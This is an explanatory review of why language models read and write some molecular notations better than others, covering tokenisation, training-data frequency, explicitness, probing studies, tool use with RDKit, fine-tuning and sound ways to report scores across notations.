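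GPT-4o counted the atoms correctly from the name, "phthalazin-1-ylhydrazine". Baker and colleagues argue that names make atom counts explicit, as *oct-* does in "octane", but no part of this name means eight, so a reader has to know that phthalazine contains eight carbons. The molecule is hydralazine, a common blood-pressure drug, so GPT-4o may have remembered its formula. The name's advantage here probably came from knowledge acquired in training.

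Across all the test molecules, the models counted atoms almost perfectly from InChI, which includes the formula. They got every element right from about 40% of the names and from considerably fewer SMILES strings. The prompt allowed only the counts as an answer, so the models couldn't work through the string first. When MolRepBench let models reason before counting the atoms of a single element, they did better with names than with canonical SMILES in only 4 of 16 configurations.

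Better counting also did little to explain better predictions. On four of the five datasets, the correlation between counting a molecule's atoms correctly and predicting its property was between −0.12 and 0.11. On FreeSolv, correct counts went with smaller errors (correlation −0.49), but counting accounts for only about 24% of the variance, and both tasks may be easier for small molecules.

Baker and colleagues tested tokenisation directly by separating the symbols in SMILES strings in three ways before giving the strings to GPT-4o. Adding spaces lowered its performance on all five datasets, and commas helped only on ClinTox. The third method wrote out every bond, which is valid but rare in SMILES, so `c1cc[nH]c1` became `c1:c:c:[nH]:c:1`. It helped on three datasets and hurt on two.

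These mixed results are weak evidence against tokenisation as a cause. The prompts included the five similar examples, which had already narrowed the gaps between notations, and the separators made the strings less familiar. The researchers didn't repeat the atom-counting test with separated symbols, where any benefit should have been clearest. They also conclude that the experiment can't rule out tokenisation.

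The number of tokens doesn't explain the ranking. Baker and colleagues found that names and InChI were no shorter than SMILES. When Raja and colleagues ran 1,000 molecules through the Qwen3 tokeniser, DeepSMILES was the most compact notation, with a median of 25 tokens, followed by canonical SMILES with 28. SELFIES needed 101, and InChI, MolJSON and CML needed even more. Yet several of the longest notations give the best results on structural tasks. Models also wrote shorter reasoning when they counted atoms in CML and MolJSON, and GPT-5 did the same when it counted bonds in MolJSON.

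### Changing only the tokeniser

Chemists have designed tokenisers that keep each atom's symbol whole. SMILES Pair Encoding starts with one token per atom and then merges adjacent tokens that often occur together, as byte-pair encoding does with letters. Atom-in-SMILES keeps the atoms separate but includes each atom's surroundings in its token. The two carbons of acetic acid, which are both `C` in ordinary SMILES, therefore become different tokens.

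*Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Ucak and colleagues in which models predicted molecular properties better with Atom-in-SMILES than with SMILES Pair Encoding or single-character tokens. Atom-in-SMILES also gives the model information about neighbouring atoms that it would otherwise have to work out, so the result is as much evidence for making that information explicit as for changing where the string is cut.

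Even two general-purpose algorithms can produce very different tokens. Heidenreich (2026), in *Where to Cut, How Deep*, compared byte-pair encoding with Unigram, which works in the opposite direction. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and repeatedly removes the pieces whose loss least reduces the probability of the training text. Both algorithms started from the same 165 basic tokens and used the same molecules. Heidenreich measured the overlap between their learned vocabularies $A$ and $B$ as

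$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap between the byte-pair encoding and Unigram vocabularies never exceeded 0.161 in 22 comparisons. At that level, two vocabularies with 859 learned tokens each would share about 238. Unigram also used 29% to 41% more tokens per molecule. On 80% to 99% of molecules, Unigram made every cut that byte-pair encoding made, so byte-pair encoding's tokens were just larger. Heidenreich trained no language models, so the study doesn't show whether either method leads to better answers.

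Earlier comparisons suggest that the choice of algorithm may matter less than whether the tokeniser can represent every symbol. Heidenreich reports that Wadell and colleagues found that this coverage explained the differences between chemical tokenisers in prediction tests. SMILES Pair Encoding replaces about 19% of the tokens in a standard collection of chemistry datasets with an "unknown" marker, which discards information. General-purpose models with byte-level tokenisers don't have this problem, so poor results from a chemical tokeniser may not apply to them.

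In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiment on a general-purpose model. They continued training Llama3-8B on a mixture of chemistry and ordinary text, once with its original tokeniser and once with 17,795 additional tokens. Most of the new tokens were common SMILES fragments, which reduced the median length of a SMILES string from 41 tokens to 10. The table gives the share of exact matches after training, calculated from their counts.

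| Task | Original tokeniser | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 4.9% | 61.7% |
| Work out a reaction's starting materials | 0.5% | 32.9% |
| Convert an IUPAC name to SMILES | 4.6% | 56.6% |
| Convert SMILES to an IUPAC name | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Convert an IUPAC name to a formula | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| Convert SMILES to a formula | 11.9% | 2.6% |

The large gains were on tasks where the model had to write SMILES. Shorter output leaves fewer chances for a mistake, although larger tokens are harder to choose correctly.

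Kalamkar and colleagues write that the model with added tokens consistently outperformed the other, but the last row shows that it was much worse at converting SMILES to a formula, which requires counting atoms. One of its new tokens is the entire string for toluene, `Cc1ccccc1`, so the seven carbons no longer appear separately. A tokeniser can therefore help a model write a notation while making it harder to count the atoms in it.

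The size of the gains is uncertain because the comparison used one trained model of each kind. The model with the original tokeniser did surprisingly badly on tasks that its training data included. Both trained models also predicted solubility with more than twice the error of the original Llama, which suggests the training itself had problems.

### Mentions are not strings

Baker and colleagues estimated how often each notation appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text. They counted 287,949 mentions of IUPAC, 251,226 of SMILES, 116,160 of InChI, 12,274 of SELFIES and 515 of DeepSMILES. IUPAC accounts for 43.1% of the mentions and SMILES for 37.6%, although the paper's main text gives 36% for SMILES.

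These figures count how often a notation's name appears, not how often anyone uses it. An article may contain hundreds of systematic names without the word "IUPAC", and a database file may contain thousands of SMILES strings under a single heading. "SMILES" and "SELFIES" are also ordinary English words that can appear in capitals. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many strings in each notation a model has processed.

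The counts fit the results without examples fairly well, since the three most mentioned notations also had the three best average scores on BBBP, BACE and ESOL. The main exception is InChI, which did better than SMILES despite having fewer than half as many mentions. Baker and colleagues conclude that frequency can't be the only cause.

They also tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which had trained on Dolma, and report that its preferences appeared similar. Its scores give little support for this. On the yes/no datasets, they ranged from 44.3 to 56.9, close to guessing. The model did best with SELFIES on BACE and with DeepSMILES on FreeSolv, and worst with names on both.

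### SELFIES and MolJSON

Frequency is a common explanation for poor results with SELFIES. In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 ten examples and asked it to write a molecule from a description. It produced exactly the right molecule 28.0% of the time in SMILES and 17.9% in SELFIES. The gap was much smaller when GPT-4 had to describe a given molecule, where it scored 0.610 with SMILES and 0.577 with SELFIES for matching the reference wording. A rare notation thus seems harder to write than to read, as was the case with ciphers.

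Tao and colleagues attribute the gap partly to SMILES being more common in training data. They note that scientific papers cite SMILES far more often than SELFIES, though this is only indirect evidence of what the training data contains. They also point out that GPT-3.5 produced valid SMILES 80.2% of the time without any examples. This shows that the model had learned SMILES, but not how much training it would have needed to learn SELFIES.

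MolJSON's performance is hard to explain by training-data frequency. The format is newer than all the models in MolRepBench, yet it often gave better results than SMILES on structural tasks, while the older SELFIES did worse than either. More exposure to a format evidently doesn't guarantee better performance.

JSON's familiarity may explain this, especially since some of the JSON in the training data probably described molecules. Raja and colleagues note that the databases PubChem and ChEMBL provide JSON records, and that the molecular editor Avogadro has its own JSON format. A model may therefore have already learned to match the identifiers in a list of bonds to entries in a list of atoms.

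This possibility weakens the case against frequency as an explanation but doesn't eliminate it. MolJSON's success shows that models don't need exposure to an exact format if they know its components. But familiar components aren't enough on their own. SELFIES uses the element symbols and square brackets of SMILES, yet a model has to work out which symbols stand for numbers before it can identify the atoms. In MolJSON, by contrast, the field names indicate what each entry means.

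### When models train on the notation

If SELFIES does badly only because it is rare, the gap should disappear when models train equally on both notations. Özçelik and Grisoni (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Deep Chemical Language Processing for Bioactivity Prediction*, trained small neural networks from scratch on either SMILES or SELFIES to predict how molecules interact with proteins, using ten datasets of up to 5,500 molecules. SMILES gave better results on the five yes/no datasets. On the five with numerical answers, SELFIES was ahead on two and about equal on the rest, with no significant difference overall. The choice of notation usually mattered less than the type of network.

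Equal exposure therefore seems to remove much of the disadvantage of SELFIES, though these networks differ too much from chat models to compare the gaps directly. The disadvantage may be harder to remove when models generate molecules. Tao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Skinnider and colleagues in which a model needed significantly more training strings in SELFIES than in SMILES to reach the same quality. If that result is right, SELFIES is both rarer and harder to learn to write.

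Further training can also change which notation a general-purpose model handles best. Qwen2.5-14B estimated logP poorly from both canonical SMILES and MolJSON, with a correlation of 0.22 for each. After the chemistry training that produced ChemDFM-R, the correlation was 0.84 for SMILES and 0.19 for MolJSON. The MolJSON strings and their tokens were the same for both models, so neither tokenisation nor explicitness can explain the new gap. Raja and colleagues infer that SMILES dominated the extra training data, but they don't report its exact composition, and the training also taught ChemDFM-R to reason before answering.

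### Evidence from hidden states

To find out what a model extracts from each notation, Raja and colleagues fitted linear probes to Qwen3-4B. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a property from a model's hidden state $h$:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to examples with known answers. If the formula predicts well on other molecules, the hidden state contains information about the property in an easily accessible form. The researchers probed layer 24 of the model's 36 for molecular weight, logP and polar surface area.

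MolJSON gave the best results, although the model had never trained on it, and SMILES also did well. CML did worse than MolJSON despite being at least as explicit, so stating atoms and bonds explicitly is not enough to make these properties easy to read from the hidden states. For logP and surface area, the model's written answers were more accurate than the probes, so part of the useful computation must happen after the model starts to answer. The probes may also have relied on string length, which grows with molecule size.

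Raja and colleagues next measured attention on 50 molecules. The last token of the prompt attended to the molecule 5 to 10 times as much in CML and MolJSON as in canonical SMILES. The molecule's own tokens attended to one another about 20 times as strongly in SMILES. The researchers suggest that compact notations increase interaction between tokens.

Length alone could produce both patterns. If attention were spread evenly over $m$ molecule tokens and 100 other prompt tokens, the molecule would receive

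$$\frac{m}{m + 100}$$

of the total. Its share would be 22% for a 28-token SMILES string and 80% for a 400-token listing. Each pair of tokens within the longer listing would also receive a smaller share. A caption in the paper describes the first measurement as normalised for length, but the text explains it by the length of the listings, so it is unclear how much of the difference remains after correction. Neither measurement shows that attention causes the differences in accuracy.

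*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of MolFormer, a specialised model trained only on canonical SMILES. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Some in the early layers track a symbol's position in the string, while later features often match atoms in a particular chemical setting, such as an oxygen double-bonded to carbon.

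Valid but non-canonical SMILES strings changed MolFormer's features more than invalid strings did. Much of the disruption began with the position features, one of which weakened when the first symbol changed from C to N. Unfamiliar order is a likely cause, because the model had trained only on canonical strings. Awkward subword splits can't have caused the disruption, because MolFormer's tokens are whole atoms, ring digits and other SMILES symbols.

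The comparison with invalid strings has limited value because starting from another atom can rearrange a whole string, while many of the errors that Kenneth and colleagues introduced affected only a few symbols. A fair test would match the amount of change. The features that remained active had similar strengths in canonical and non-canonical strings, so the model retained some information about the structure.

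### Comparing the explanations

The table combines token counts from MolRepBench with mentions in Dolma and shows how a reader can find the number of carbon atoms.

| Notation | Median tokens | Mentions in Dolma | Finding the number of carbons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSMILES | 25 | 515 | Count symbols |
| Canonical SMILES | 28 | 251,226 (all SMILES) | Count symbols |
| IUPAC name | 47 | 287,949 | Interpret word parts and add |
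| SELFIES | 101 | 12,274 | Count symbols, except those used as numbers |
| InChI | Over 101 | 116,160 | Copy from the formula |
| MolJSON | Over 101 | None, published later | Count labelled entries |

SELFIES is long, rare and indirect, so all three explanations predict that models will do badly on it. We therefore can't use their low scores to decide which explanation is right.

Comparing DeepSMILES with SMILES gives better evidence for the effect of frequency, because the two have similar lengths and neither states the number of atoms. Without examples, models scored 7 points lower on BBBP with DeepSMILES than with SMILES, and some rejected DeepSMILES strings as corrupted SMILES. But DeepSMILES also has different rules for branches and rings, which may make it harder to read regardless of familiarity.

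InChI and MolJSON provide the best evidence that explicitness explains the differences. Both use more tokens than SMILES and are probably less familiar to models, yet models count atoms from them more accurately. Models also did much better with CML than with MolJSON on hydrogen-bond donors, which supports the same explanation.

Names work best for matching molecules to written descriptions, where chemical vocabulary is more useful than a list of atoms. How explicit a notation is therefore depends on the task. It also depends on the model, because a word such as "ester" is explicit only to a model that has learned its meaning.

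### How to separate the causes

Researchers could test several of these explanations without training a new model. To test whether MolJSON benefits from the familiarity of JSON, they could replace its punctuation and field names with arbitrary symbols and define those symbols in the prompt. To test explicitness, they could delete the hydrogen counts from CML or add a molecular formula to a SMILES string. To test tokenisation, they could give a model the same SMILES string with one token per atom, although a model that has never trained on text tokenised this way may be at a disadvantage.

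Researchers could measure all three effects together by extending the training experiment suggested for ciphers. They would invent eight notations for the same molecules, one for each combination of two token sizes, two amounts of training data and two levels of explicitness. For example, they could train on 10,000 or 10 million strings, and either state or omit the number of hydrogens on each atom. The notations would need symbols that don't occur in the original training data. Researchers would assign these symbols to the eight conditions at random and repeat the experiment with several assignments, so that the result doesn't depend on which symbols each notation happened to get.

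The average effect of frequency would then be

$$\overline{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{common}} - \overline{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{rare}},$$

where each term is the mean accuracy over the four notations with that amount of training. The same calculation works for token size and explicitness. The design would also reveal interactions, such as whether small tokens help only when a notation is rare. Adding neutral symbols to the shorter strings would keep length from distorting the comparison.

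The test should include questions that depend on hydrogens and questions that don't. If explicitness works as proposed, stating the hydrogen counts should improve answers to the first kind and make little difference to the second. If it improves both equally, the extra symbols are probably helping in some other way, such as by making the boundaries between atoms easier to recognise.

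## How can one get reliable answers from a model on unusual encodings?

The safest method is to let software handle every step that has exact rules, such as converting a notation or counting atoms, and use the model for the rest. A better notation, worked examples and longer reasoning also help, but the model can still misread the string. Asking the same question in several notations can expose an error, but matching answers are only weak evidence that the answer is correct. Small models fine-tuned on a few hundred molecules have learned to write valid strings but not to convert unfamiliar molecules.

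### Converting the input before asking

A program can rewrite a SMILES string in a notation that the model reads more accurately. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how RDKit and a similar toolkit, Open Babel, parse and convert formats, produce canonical strings, and check valence and handedness. In *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026), for example, a program takes the molecule's graph from RDKit and puts a list of labelled atoms and bonds in the prompt.

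Converting the encoding with a parser avoids the errors a model makes when it does the conversion itself. GPT-5 got about 8% of its conversions from SMILES to MolJSON wrong. A parser adds almost no overhead apart from a longer prompt. The main risk is losing information. For example, MolJSON can't record handedness, and OPSIN can't parse every valid chemical name. Converting the result back and comparing it with the original reveals most such losses.

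For a known cipher, a few lines of code can decode the text exactly. Code can also check a model's decoding by enciphering it again. If the rot-13 ciphertext is "bjy" and the model answers "own", enciphering "own" gives "bja", so the answer is wrong. An unknown cipher is harder, because someone has to identify the rule before writing the code.

Software can sometimes also calculate the answer. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open models on 504 multiple-choice questions about properties that RDKit can compute, such as the number of non-hydrogen atoms. The molecules appeared as canonical SMILES, randomised SMILES, InChI or IUPAC names. Guessing would score 25%.

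| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning, no tools | Model can call RDKit | RDKit's result in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 57% | 75% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42% | 54% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 50% | 55% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49% | 55% | 100% | 100% |

The scores in the last column show that the models could use a result they were given. They don't show that the models understood the molecules, because RDKit supplied both the tool results and the reference answers, which made the task close to copying. When the researchers replaced the tools with ones that always returned "no information", accuracy fell back to between 33% and 51%, so the improvement came from RDKit's results and not from the extra steps.

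A model that relies on software also repeats the software's mistakes. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced 27% of the software's results with wrong options in a test on molecules, and 20% in a similar test on graphs, accuracy fell by up to 26 points.

### Letting the model call a tool

Phi-4 scored much lower when it had to request RDKit's result because it often didn't ask. It called a tool in only half of its attempts. Let $c$ be the share of attempts with a call, $a_1$ the accuracy with a call and $a_0$ the accuracy without one. Then

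$$\mathrm{Acc} = c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0.$$

Models that made a call were right 97% to 100% of the time. With calls on half the questions ($c = 0.5$) and 98% accuracy on those ($a_1 = 0.98$), an overall accuracy of 75% implies about 52% accuracy on the rest ($a_0$), the same as Phi-4's score when it answered directly.

Small changes to the prompt affected how often models called the tool. Qwen3-8B's call frequency varied by 43 percentage points across five wordings of the same instruction, and replacing SMILES with an IUPAC name lowered it by a third. Models tended to call the tool least when asked for only the answer. With that wording, Qwen2.5-72B called it in at most 3% of attempts, compared with at least 61% for the other wordings. When the researchers declared the tools in each model's own tool-calling format instead of describing them in plain text, all three models they tested called one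 every time.

The tools in this experiment automatically received the correct molecule. In ordinary use, a model often has to copy the SMILES string into the tool call, and if it gets one character wrong, the tool may return a correct result for a different molecule. To help catch such errors, the tool can return the canonical SMILES of the molecule it analysed, so that a program can compare it with the original.

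Tools can also make answers worse. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) gave two models from 2024 access to 29 tools, including database search, Python and neural networks that predict reactions.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert SMILES to an IUPAC name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Predict a reaction product | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
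| School and college questions | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| College calculations | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate questions | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

The tools helped greatly on tasks that depend on molecular notation and mostly hurt on exam questions. A chemist examined the errors that GPT-4o made with tools and found that more than 99% of those on the specialised tasks came from the tools, mainly from the neural networks. On the school and college questions, more than 90% of the errors were small reasoning mistakes. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question.

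Models specialised for chemistry may benefit least from tools. *MolDesignBench* (2026) reports that these models gained little in molecular design because they rarely called the tools. The best system of any kind succeeded on only 38% of the tasks that required designing a new molecule and 43% of those that required improving an existing one.

Tool use can take many tokens when the model has to work out a procedure by itself. In *VIALS* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, tools raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy from 24.4% to 64.2% but multiplied its token use by 182. Across the systems tested, token use rose by a factor of 10 to 432. A single RDKit call on a SMILES string should use far fewer tokens.

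A model can also write code that edits a molecule instead of writing out the new string itself. In pilot trials for *Coder as Editor* (2025), numbering the atoms in the SMILES string made a model's responses more stable. The numbers also let the code refer to each atom unambiguously.

### Notation, examples and reasoning

The prompt matters more for the many useful questions that no program can answer, such as what a drug treats. Lists of atoms and bonds such as MolJSON usually work best for questions about structure, IUPAC names for matching written descriptions, and everyday names for facts about well-known drugs. These rankings are averages over particular models and molecules, so a user should test the candidate notations on a few dozen items with known answers. Runcie and colleagues and Raja and colleagues tested one input notation at a time, so their results don't show whether including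 two in the same prompt would help.

Examples can help with a rare notation, as they did for SELFIES and DeepSMILES, but a higher score doesn't prove that the model learned to read it. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) describes a way to test for learning. It replaces words consistently, so that "school" always becomes "apple", for instance. If $c$ is this substitution and $h$ gives the right answer for ordinary text, the right answer for an enciphered text $x'$ is

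$$g(x') = h\bigl(c^{-1}(x')\bigr).$$

The inverse $c^{-1}$ exists because each word has its own replacement. When the replacements vary at random, there is no code to learn, but the examples still show the task and the form of the answer. The difference between the model's scores with fixed and random replacements therefore measures how much it learned about the code.

More reasoning often helps when the model has to work through a string, as Runcie and colleagues found with o3-mini, although the benefit can level off. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, reasoning without tools raised scores by only 5 to 12 points over answering directly, while access to RDKit raised them by 23 to 56. They tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, so a reasoning model might gain more. Long reasoning also takes time and tokens, and the model can reach its output limit before it answers.

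### Fine-tuning on equivalent notations

If a model can't relate two notations, further training on matched pairs might teach it to. Deng and Morris (2026) tested this in *MolReps* with 200 molecules, each in ten forms: canonical and randomised versions of SMILES, SELFIES and DeepSMILES, plus InChI, CML, an IUPAC name and a drawing. They wrote 48 questions per molecule, or 9,600 in total. Each question gave the molecule in one form and asked for its standard string in SMILES, SELFIES, DeepSMILES or InChI.

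The researchers trained two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, one for text only and one that also accepts images. Each run took about six hours on a single graphics card. They randomly assigned 80% of the questions to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, so nearly every molecule in the test set had also appeared in training. A separate test used 20 new molecules. The table shows the text-only model before and after training.

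| Test | Valid outputs | Exact matches | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules seen in training | 20.15% → 90.69% | 4.01% → 75.13% | 0.06 → 0.81 |
| New molecules | 20.35% → 58.12% | 3.86% → 3.09% | 0.06 → 0.22 |

An exact match has the same InChIKey as the right molecule. Similarity measures how many small structural fragments the two molecules share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version that accepts images showed the same pattern on text questions, with exact matches rising from 7.11% to 73.14% on familiar molecules but falling from 6.44% to 2.29% on new ones.

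A model can succeed on the first test from memory. Each molecule has 44 text questions but only four possible answers, so each answer string belongs to 11 questions. When one of those questions is in the test, about eight of the other ten are in the training set. The model has therefore already been trained to write the required string and only needs to recognise which molecule the question is about. Deng and Morris acknowledge this overlap and conclude that the learning was largely specific to the molecules.

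The results for InChI also suggest recall. After training, the two models converted SMILES to InChI with 100% accuracy on familiar molecules. GPT-5-mini, a far more capable model, wrote no correct InChI in 2,100 attempts on other molecules. A small model seems unlikely to have learned a general procedure for writing InChI from 200 molecules.

The small drop on new molecules, from 3.86% to 3.09%, doesn't show that training damaged an existing skill. The drop is about the size of the standard error on each figure, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 880 text questions come from only 20 molecules. The original model probably couldn't convert molecules in the first place. On familiar molecules, it answered correctly only when the question gave a randomised string and asked for the standard string in the same notation. The grader compares molecules rather than strings, so a model could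 get these questions right by copying the input.

The model did learn to write strings that follow the rules of each notation. Valid outputs on new molecules nearly tripled while exact matches stayed near 3%, so the share of valid outputs that were correct fell from about 19% to 5%. This may be worse for a user than the original behaviour, because a parser rejects invalid strings but accepts a valid string for the wrong molecule. Some of the increase in similarity probably also comes from the rise in valid outputs, since an invalid string has no structure to compare.

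Deng and Morris nevertheless report an average relative improvement of 27.84% on MolRepBench, which would raise a score of 40% to about 51%. This doesn't contradict the result on new molecules, because most MolRepBench tasks require a count, a property or a choice, not an exact conversion. Models could improve on these tasks by extracting more from the string or just by giving more answers in a usable form.

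Familiar molecules may also have contributed to the gain. Six of the eight MolRepBench tasks use ChEBI-20, and the 200 training molecules come from a closely related dataset. Deng and Morris describe the gain as positive transfer but say it doesn't prove that the model grasped the notation better. A stricter test would exclude all training molecules and include a control model with the same amount of training on other chemistry questions.

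Two hundred molecules are also very few, so the experiment doesn't rule out teaching conversion by fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on about 274,000 examples of translation between SMILES and IUPAC names. It then correctly translated 45.3% of test names into SMILES and 12.7% of SMILES strings into names. With this training, its reaction predictions from the two notations agreed 23.0% of the time, up from 14.7%, but were no more accurate.

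### Comparing answers across notations

Asking the same question in two notations costs about twice as much and can reveal errors. If a question has one right answer and the two replies differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. With $n_{11}$ molecules right in both notations and $n_{00}$ wrong in both, let $s$ be the share of those $n_{00}$ on which the two wrong answers are the same. The probability that an agreed answer is right is

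$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11} + s\,n_{00}}.$$

The table shows two invented cases with 100 four-option questions. In both, the model is right 70% of the time in each notation.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both notations | 49 | 65 |
| Right in only one | 42 | 10 |
| Same wrong answer in both | 3 | 22 |
| Different wrong answers | 6 | 3 |
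| Agreed answers that are right | 94% | 75% |

Agreement between notations raises confidence in an answer from 70% to 94% if the errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, agreement raises confidence only to 75%, and 22 of the 30 wrong answers in each notation pass the check.

When the same model answers a question once from a SMILES string and once from the molecule's name, errors in the two answers are likely to share a cause. Changing the notation changes how the model parses the molecule but not what it has learned about chemistry. If it has learned a false fact about a drug or tends to answer "no", it can give the same wrong answer both times. Agreement between the answers is therefore better evidence that the model parsed the string correctly than that it has learned the relevant chemistry.

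A model trained to give the same answer across encodings can still be wrong. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty for disagreement between predictions from SMILES and predictions from names. The penalty made the two agree on 46 of 300 reactions where they had previously differed. More than half of the 46 were complicated reactions, on which the model often went from two different answers to the same wrong one.

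Before any such training, agreement was too rare to be much use. When Yan and colleagues asked general-purpose models to predict reaction products, agreement beyond chance was between 0% and 1%. Their strict string matching may have missed some agreement, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which is the value of $s$ used for the shared errors above. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though a user may not know in advance which model is best. At least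 one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded many right answers.

Asking a model the same question several times is more useful when software can check the answers. On familiar molecules, one of Deng and Morris's trained models was right on 67.9% of questions with one attempt, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 86.7%. All 16 were right on only 39.1%, so a user without such software would often have to guess which answer was right.

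### A worked query

Suppose a user has the SMILES string for acetic acid, `OC(=O)C`, and wants the molecule formed by replacing the acidic hydrogen with a methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens). The result is methyl acetate. A chemistry program could make this edit without a model, so it is easy to see what each check catches.

1. **Validate the string.** RDKit parses `OC(=O)C` and returns the canonical form, `CC(=O)O`. It would reject `OC(=OC`, which has an unclosed parenthesis. It would accept `OC(=O)CC`, a valid string for a different acid, so the program should also compare the formula, C2H4O2, with the one the user expects.
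2. **Convert it.** A program writes the molecule in MolJSON, with carbons C1 and C2 and oxygens O1 and O2. O1 has the double bond, and O2 carries the hydrogen. The program converts the listing back to canonical SMILES to confirm that nothing has changed.
3. **Ask.** The prompt contains the listing and asks the model to replace the hydrogen on O2 with a methyl group, keep the existing identifiers and return the whole molecule in MolJSON. A correct reply adds one atom and one bond:

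```
{"id": "C3", "element": "C"}
{"source": "O2", "target": "C3", "order": 1}
```

4. **Decode the output.** A program builds a graph from the reply, and RDKit checks the valences and writes the canonical SMILES.
5. **Compare structures.** The program compares that string with the canonical SMILES of the expected molecule, `COC(C)=O`.

The table shows what happens if the model attaches the new carbon to different atoms.

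| New carbon attached to | Decoded molecule | Valid? | Formula C3H6O2? | Right structure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2 | `COC(C)=O`, methyl acetate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C1 | `CCC(=O)O`, propanoic acid | Yes | Yes | No |
| O1 | None, because O1 would have three bonds | No | – | – |

A validity check catches only the error in the last row. Propanoic acid also has the right formula, so only comparing the structures reveals that it is the wrong molecule.

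If a check fails, the program can return the specific error to the model and ask again. For questions that software can't settle by calculation, such as whether the molecule is toxic, these steps confirm only that the model received the right molecule. The answer itself has to be checked against a database or an experiment.

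## What does a score in one notation say about capability?

A score in one notation shows how well a model does a task when it reads or writes that notation. A model with the necessary knowledge can still score low if it misreads the string. A high score doesn't show that the model will succeed in other notations. Sometimes it doesn't even show that the model can do the task, because the way a dataset writes its molecules can reveal the answers.

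### "Can", "cannot" and "reliably"

Let $a(\nu)$ be a model's accuracy in notation $\nu$, with the task, prompt and reasoning effort held constant. Let $t$ be the accuracy that counts as success. Three common claims each need different evidence.

| Claim | Condition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | $a(\nu) \ge t$ for at least one notation | A high score in one notation |
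| The model cannot do the task | $a(\nu) < t$ for every notation | Low scores even in the best notation found |
| The model does the task reliably | $a(\nu) \ge t$ for every notation that users will supply | A high score in each of those notations |

GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the molecular design problems in SMILES and 95.3% in MolJSON. If success means solving 90%, an evaluator who tested only SMILES would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 can't do the task. An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a skill carries over from one notation to another. The chemistry model ChemDFM-R wrote many correct molecules in SMILES but almost none in MolJSON.

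Nobody can try every notation, so testing can't fully establish that a model is unable to do something, only that it failed in the notations tested. Those failures are stronger evidence of inability if the notations differ widely and include the ones that usually suit the task, such as a list of atoms and bonds for a question about structure. If a model can't say what a drug treats when given its SMILES string, an evaluator should also try the drug's everyday name before concluding that the model lacks the fact.

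For reliability, the best score matters less than the mix of notations in real use. If a share $w(\nu)$ of queries arrives in notation $\nu$, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,a(\nu).$$

When GPT-5 counted the bonds between two atoms, its accuracy was 98.5% with MolJSON, 92.2% with SMILES and 82.7% with IUPAC names. If 70% of users supplied SMILES and 30% supplied names, the expected accuracy would be about 89%, but those who supplied names would still get only 82.7%. Accuracy should therefore be reported separately for each notation. A service that converted every input to MolJSON without errors could expect about 98.5%, though that figure would describe the model and the converter together.

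### Choosing the best notation

Trying several notations and reporting the highest score makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in each of nine notations, and an evaluator tests each notation with 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the nine scores is on average 1.485 standard errors too high:

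$$60 + 1.485 \times 4.9 \approx 67.3.$$

The evaluator would therefore report about 67% for a model that is right 60% of the time. The inflation is usually smaller when every notation uses the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all nine scores together.

The remedy is to choose the notation using one set of questions and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, recommends this for elicitation in general in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Elicitation is the choice of prompt, format, tools and effort used to bring out what a model can do. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

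Those proportions can leave too few questions for a precise result. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave about 50 for the final score, and at 60% accuracy the 95% interval would extend about 14 points in each direction. Many gaps between notations are smaller than that. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. An evaluator comparing only a few notations could therefore reserve more questions for the final score.

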